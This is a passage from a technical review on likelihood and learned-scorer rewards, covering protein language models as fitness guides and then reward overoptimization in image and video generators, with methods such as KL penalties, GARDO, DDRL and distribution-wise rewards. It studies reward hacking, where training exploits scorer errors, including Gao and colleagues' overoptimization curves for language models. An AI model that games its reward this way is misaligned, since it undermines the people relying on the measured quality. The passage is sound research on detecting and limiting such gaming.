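A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a language model can learn from protein sequences much as it learns from text. The likelihood the model assigns to a sequence then serves as a guide to fitness, meaning how well the protein does in a laboratory measurement such as binding or stability. *Artificial intelligence-aided protein engineering* (2023) explains that natural proteins usually function, so a sequence that resembles them has a better chance of functioning too. Evolution has in effect selected the training data, as Escontrela and colleagues did by choosing expert videos.

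Many protein models learn by filling in hidden amino acids instead of writing the chain from left to right. They don't give a likelihood directly, so researchers hide each position in turn and add up

PLL = Σ log p(amino acid i | all the others)

which they call the pseudo-log-likelihood. *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation* (2024) tested a faster version, which avoids hiding the positions one at a time, against 61 sets of laboratory measurements. It was competitive with other models of similar size that use only the sequence.

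*ProGen2* (2022) found that agreement between likelihood and measured fitness peaked at 764 million parameters and then declined, although the larger models predicted natural sequences better. Most of the fitness measurements covered variants only one or two changes away from a natural protein. *ProtFIM* (2023) reports the opposite trend for GB1, a small protein that binds antibodies. The average rank correlation between likelihood and fitness was −0.21 for the smallest ProGen2 model, −0.11 for a medium one and 0.24 for a large one. Selecting the most probable variants under the two smaller models would therefore have favored less fit proteins.

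Cade Gordon, Amy Lu and Pieter Abbeel looked for the cause in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* (2024), using hundreds of sets of measurements. The likelihood a model assigned to the natural starting protein largely determined how useful the model was. Predictions were poor when that likelihood was very low or very high. Further training on related sequences helped when it was very low. Poor predictions at very high likelihoods matter more for a reward, because optimisation moves toward high likelihoods, where the model may no longer distinguish good variants from bad ones.

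Pseudo-log-likelihood also rewards repetition especially strongly. For example, a random chain of 100 amino acids followed by an exact copy of itself has a true log-likelihood of about −100 × ln 20, or −300 nats, nearly all of it from the first half, because the copy is easy to predict. In pseudo-log-likelihood, each position is hidden in turn while the rest stay visible, so a model that has learned to copy can fill in every missing amino acid from the other half. Both halves then score near zero, which is almost perfect, even though the sequence doesn't resemble any natural protein.

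Designers have therefore combined the likelihood with other terms. In *Language models generalize beyond natural proteins* (2022), Robert Verkuil, Ori Kabeli and colleagues searched for new sequences using a protein model's likelihood and a penalty for unnatural frequencies of short amino-acid strings, which counteracts repetition. Many of the designs also had to match a target structure. Of 228 designs made in the laboratory, 152 formed soluble single molecules. This is a good result for the combined method, but solubility is only a first requirement for a useful protein.

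Likelihood alone has worked for choosing small changes to proteins. In *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models* (2023), Brian Hie, Varun Shanker and colleagues picked mutations that several models rated as more probable than the original amino acid. The models had no information about what the antibodies should bind to. After two rounds with at most 20 variants of each antibody, binding had improved up to sevenfold in four highly developed antibodies and up to 160-fold in three less developed ones. The researchers used likelihood only to propose candidates close to a working antibody and chose which to keep by laboratory measurement, so a probable but useless sequence would have been discarded after one test.

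## Distribution shift during training and the methods that limit it

A generator can move far from its starting point over thousands of training updates, and the scorer must then rate outputs unlike those it was trained on. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Unlike the antibody search in the previous section, this training has no laboratory test to check the generator's results.

### Where the shift comes from

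Training itself is one source of distribution shift. *CoRe* trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed scorer that works on the generator's compressed codes. Over 1,000 updates, the average score of generated videos rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while real videos stayed near 0.55. Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8, and image quality also fell. In a plot of the scorer's internal features, the generated videos formed their own cluster, and only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The scorer gave videos in that cluster uniformly high scores even though it had learned nothing about the cluster.

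Scorers also go out of date as generators improve, because people's choices between pictures from older generators may depend on faults that newer ones no longer produce. *DiT-Reward* (2026) therefore treats HPDv3, a preference dataset with pictures from more recent generators, as the best guide to how well scorers work now.

Finally, a scorer may be used in a setting that differs from the one it was trained in. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, point out that most scorers were trained on small images, such as 224 by 224 pixels, while generators now produce images of 1,024 by 1,024. Shrinking an image that much discards about 95% of its pixels, so the scorer can miss faults in the fine detail. The unfamiliar Pong scoreboard similarly distorted a likelihood reward.

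### How a tiny average error can mislead

A scorer can be almost perfect on average and still ruin a generator, because training seeks out the pictures it overrates. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of picture:

- half are plain, with a true quality of 4
- 49.9% are good, with a true quality of 6
- 0.1% contain something the scorer overrates, with a true quality of 2 and a score of 8

The scorer has no error on the first two kinds, so its average error is only 0.006 points. The table shows what the ideal policy produces as the KL penalty weakens.

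| Policy | Plain | Good | Overrated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| β = 1 | 11.8% | 86.9% | 1.3% | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.6% | 88.7% | 9.7% | 6.16 | 5.58 |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.1% | 14.3% | 85.7% | 7.71 | 2.57 |

True quality rises at first because the scorer correctly favours good pictures over plain ones. It then falls as the overrated pictures become most of the output, and the average error grows to more than 5 points although the scorer hasn't changed.

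Underrating a picture does less damage than overrating it, because training just makes underrated pictures rarer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an error that is the same for every picture does no damage, because the ranking stays correct. Errors do the most damage when the scorer overrates the pictures that training makes more common.

### The rise and fall of true quality

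The classic measurements of this pattern come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" scorer in place of human judges and trained policies on imperfect scorers. As a policy moved away from the original model, the gold score rose and then declined. With reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

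where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the imperfect scorer's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The gain is gone entirely at log d = a/b, which is 2.7 times as far out, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on human choices, without a separate scorer.

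He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report the closest equivalent for images in *GARDO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps to raise its GenEval score, and measured other scores that were not included in the reward. GARDO is also the name of the method they propose, described below.

| Training | GenEval (reward) | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
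| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 5.07 | 21.8 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 5.15 | 21.7 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 15.9 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 5.09 | 25.0 |

In the first three rows, HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic score all rise and then fall as the reward increases. HPSv3 followed the same pattern (9.70, 9.89, 8.32) in a second experiment, which rewarded legible text. This fits the curve for language models, though each experiment has only three points and the scores are imperfect measures of true quality.

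Quality doesn't always decline during a training run. *Z-Reward* (2026) trained an image generator on a learned score, and people confirmed the improvement in a blind evaluation. But a curve for overall quality can hide a problem. In robot experiments, *CriticHack* (2026) found that the success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

True quality should follow a similar curve when the reward is a likelihood. The covariance formula given earlier implies that quality peaks when more probable outputs no longer tend to be better. Kim and Cho's mixed results are consistent with this, but they didn't measure how quality changed as the trained model moved further from the original.

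### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty limits how common a rare kind of output can become. If the reference model makes some kind of picture with probability ε, a policy that makes nothing else has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/ε) from the reference model. That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million picture but only 2.3 nats for a one-in-ten picture. The penalty is therefore good at preventing outputs that the reference model almost never makes, but much worse at preventing a common fault from becoming more frequent.

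The penalty also slows learning. In the table above, the GenEval score was 13 points lower with the penalty after the same number of steps. On a counting task, He and colleagues' generator improved from 28% accuracy before training to 77% without a penalty, 56% with β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. For language models, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, which suggests that it had little effect beyond that of stopping training early.

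The problem is more basic when the reward is the reference model's own log-likelihood, because the reward and the reference model then always favour the same picture. With a preference score, the reference model is a separate source of evidence and can outweigh an error in the reward. Suppose a blurred copy of a photo is 100 nats more probable than the original under that model. With the exponent of 1 + 1/β derived earlier, the ideal policy makes the gap 200 nats when β = 1 and 101 nats when β = 100. No penalty strength brings it below 100. The penalty still limits the loss of variety, and a very strong one keeps the policy close to where it started, but it never favours the sharper photo.

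The penalty can also fail for a practical reason, according to *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). In a diffusion model, the penalty is the squared difference between the noise predictions of the policy and the reference model on partly denoised images from the policy. As those images become less like the reference model's training data, its predictions become unreliable. When Ye and colleagues trained the video generator Cosmos2.5 with a strong penalty, the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared later. A stable KL divergence is therefore not good evidence that output quality has held up.

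### Limiting the weights instead

Luo and colleagues limited changes to the generator's parameters, and this is the one remedy here, apart from KL penalties and added rewards, that has a test with a likelihood reward. They trained a generator to make a picture in four steps, and one of their rewards was the conditional likelihood log p(c|x), whose gradient they estimated from the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without the prompt. Maximising this reward on its own failed. They then added two things:

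- a penalty on the squared distance between the generator's parameters and their original values
- a random amount of fresh noise at each step, which varied the style and layout of the training pictures

With both, the pictures had reasonable quality. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it isn't clear how much exaggeration remained. The approach avoids the circularity of a KL penalty, because the distance between two sets of parameters doesn't depend on the probabilities either model assigns to pictures. But a small change in parameters can sometimes change the pictures a lot.

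### Penalties for suspicious pictures

GARDO (He et al.) applies the KL penalty only to pictures whose reward looks untrustworthy. It ranks each batch of pictures by the reward and by two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, then penalizes the pictures that rank much higher by the reward than by the other two, about 10% of the total. The method also resets the reference model to the current policy from time to time and gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the others in their group.

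In the GenEval experiment, GARDO matched the reward reached without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. The HPSv3 score still fell slightly, from 9.70 before training to 9.27, whereas the ordinary penalty raised it to 10.17. GARDO is therefore better suited to reaching a high reward quickly than to producing the best-looking images. The extra scorers need little computation for images, but He and colleagues leave open whether the method is practical for video. Resetting the reference model also removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can drift.

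He and colleagues did not try a likelihood reward. The two extra scorers would probably flag blank pictures, but the method would then apply a KL penalty, which only weakly discourages pictures that are probable under the reference model. Lowering the reward of flagged pictures directly might work better.

Another of their findings applies to any reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. Leaving out this division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 in the text experiment and barely changed the reward.

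### Real data alongside the reward

Ye and colleagues' method, DDRL, replaces the usual KL penalty with ordinary training on real data. At each update, the policy is trained both to increase the reward on its own outputs and to remove noise from real videos. The denoising term is, up to a constant, a KL divergence in the opposite direction. It is large when the policy gives a low probability to something in the data, so it discourages the policy from forgetting what real videos look like. Because the noisy videos are made from real ones, this term's training signal stays reliable however strange the policy's outputs become.

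They tested the method on Cosmos2.5 with two learned video rewards. Fifteen researchers made about 9,600 comparisons without knowing which method had produced each video. The table gives results for the smaller model with the VideoAlign reward. The vote columns give the percentage of comparisons each method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Training | Reward, from text | Votes against DDRL | Reward, from an image | Votes against DDRL |
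|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO (no KL penalty) | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO (KL penalty) | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.177 | – |

People preferred DDRL's videos in every comparison, although DanceGRPO reached higher rewards. In the text-to-video test, DDRL beat the other two methods by smaller margins than it beat the untrained model, so they may have improved the videos too. Ye and colleagues kept these runs short to limit the damage from training. After twice as many updates, people preferred the untrained model's videos to those of either of the other two methods.

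DDRL also worked without real data. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, using pictures from the original model instead of real ones. Reading accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82, compared with 0.85 for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which tended to simplify the picture around a large central caption. DDRL's pictures beat Flow-GRPO's by 22 percentage points and DanceGRPO's by 53.

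The method achieves somewhat lower reward and needs a suitable set of examples. It doesn't need a reference model in memory, and one version takes about as much computation as training without a penalty.

No one has tested DDRL with a likelihood reward. Ye and colleagues prove that its ideal policy is proportional to p_data(x) × exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is the log-likelihood under an accurate model of the data, the policy is proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), as it is with an ordinary KL penalty. DDRL's real examples could make training more stable, but this result suggests they wouldn't remove the preference for probable images.

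Likelihood may be more useful here as a warning sign than as a reward. Ye and colleagues observed that once a generator's denoising error had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly the product of reward hacking. Measuring this error requires no human ratings, and the generator isn't trained to influence it.

### Scorers that learn during training

Another approach is to keep training the scorer on the policy's latest outputs. *CoRe* updates the scorer up to ten times for each generator update. The scorer learns to rate good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. Without the poor real videos, the scorer would only need to separate real videos from generated ones, and it could do that using some trivial sign of artificial origin.

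Updating the scorer wasn't enough to keep Dynamic Degree from falling. In one version, the generator was trained to reach a fixed score of 0.9, but the scorer gave both real and generated videos about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so the reward kept changing the generator, and Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9. In another version, the generator only had to match the score of a real video with the same prompt. It met this target on 44% of its updates, and the reward had no effect on those updates. Dynamic Degree ended at 69.4.

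The test used 72 videos, so the difference between the two versions is 50 moving videos against 41. This supports the relative target, but a larger test could give a noticeably different gap. Adding a term that made the features of generated videos resemble those of real ones raised Dynamic Degree above 80. It also lowered subject consistency from 96.4 to about 91 and image quality from 67.9 to about 61 in the detailed results. The whole run took about eight GPU-hours. *CoRe* reports no human ratings.

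Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, combine an updated video scorer with training on real data. Their scorer examines how pixels move, including changes in brightness that the motion doesn't explain. These unexplained changes are the prediction error of a very simple model in which every pixel keeps its brightness as it moves. When they minimised this error directly, the videos became blurry and static, much as theory predicts for output likelihood. They instead trained the scorer to recognise the pattern of errors in real videos.

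Neither study used a generative model's likelihood as the reward. Kim and Cho's updated scorer learned to assign higher probability to its own pictures, while *CoRe* trains the scorer to rate generated videos below good real ones. Updating the scorer is therefore a safeguard only if the updates draw on outside evidence, such as real videos.

The relative target would be easier to adapt to pictures. A generated picture could earn no further reward once its likelihood reached that of a real picture with the same prompt, much as CALIF's ceiling limits the reward for text. But real pictures differ widely in detail, so a target based on one would be unreliable. An average over several might work better.

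### Several rewards at once

Combining scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues assume that good pictures get high scores from every scorer, while each scorer has its own bad pictures that it overrates. In their experiments, HPS, ImageReward and CLIP gave poor results when used separately but reasonable pictures when combined. Without the penalty on parameter changes, even the combination could collapse. Their assumption is also doubtful for scorers built on the same CLIP features, which may share a weakness such as overrating written words.

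In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that rewards can conflict. After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score was 7.3% higher, but two human-preference scores were 2.8% and 4.4% lower. They also found that the highest achievable score differs a lot between prompts, so a single target for all prompts is too high for some of them.

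The method first makes 50 pictures for each prompt and keeps the Pareto frontier, the pictures that no other picture matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of new pictures toward this frontier using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. A vision-language model periodically checks for signs of reward hacking and removes scorers that cause it.

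Ten annotators preferred the resulting pictures to the untrained model's 76% of the time, and to those produced by training on the best single reward 61% of the time. The new pictures beat the untrained model's on all four scores for only 17% of prompts, compared with 14% for the best single reward and the 6% expected if the scores were independent coin flips. Making the initial pictures took about 12% of the training time, and each later step took 3% longer. In He and colleagues' experiments, a simpler weighted sum of rewards slowed progress on the main reward.

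Ba and colleagues' method has not been tested with output likelihood as one of its scores, and adding it would be risky. The most probable of the 50 pictures would always be on the frontier, because no other picture could beat it on likelihood. If that picture were the plainest one, it would become a training target however badly it scored on everything else. An ordinary combination with a token likelihood has worked better. For example, ArtifactReward made pictures from HPS-trained generators more realistic.

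### Rewards for whole batches

All the rewards so far judge one output at a time, so they can't tell whether a generator keeps making the same picture. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, reward a set of pictures for resembling a set of real ones. They use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of an image classifier's features in the two sets. For a single feature it is

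(m_real − m_gen)² + (s_real − s_gen)²

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. A generator that always makes the same picture has s_gen = 0, so it pays a penalty of s_real² even if that picture is perfectly average.

FID usually needs about 50,000 images, far too many to generate for each update. One method instead keeps a set of 5,000 generated images, replaces 50 of them with new ones, and computes the FID of the whole set. The 50 new images share the resulting reward, so a good image can receive a low reward because of the others in its batch.

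They tested the batch reward on SiT, a model that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77 (lower is better). Training the same model on ImageReward raised FID to 34.26, and the pictures became less varied and acquired rainbow patterns. The comparison favours the batch reward, which trained the model to lower FID. With the batch reward, a similar distance based on a different network's features also fell, from 230 to 165. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but there were no human ratings.

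The best run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. Most of the gain disappeared when the trained model used the faster sampling method that is normally preferred, which adds no fresh noise. The researchers avoided this problem by using the reward only to choose how to average saved versions of a model, but this improved FID much less, from 3.74 to 3.52. The method also needs real pictures that represent what users want. These are easy to find for ImageNet categories but much harder for a prompt such as a dolphin riding a bike.

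For a likelihood reward, the natural batch-level version is the full entropy bonus described earlier. Entropy is hard to estimate for images, but ProlificDreamer's second network served a similar purpose for 3D objects.
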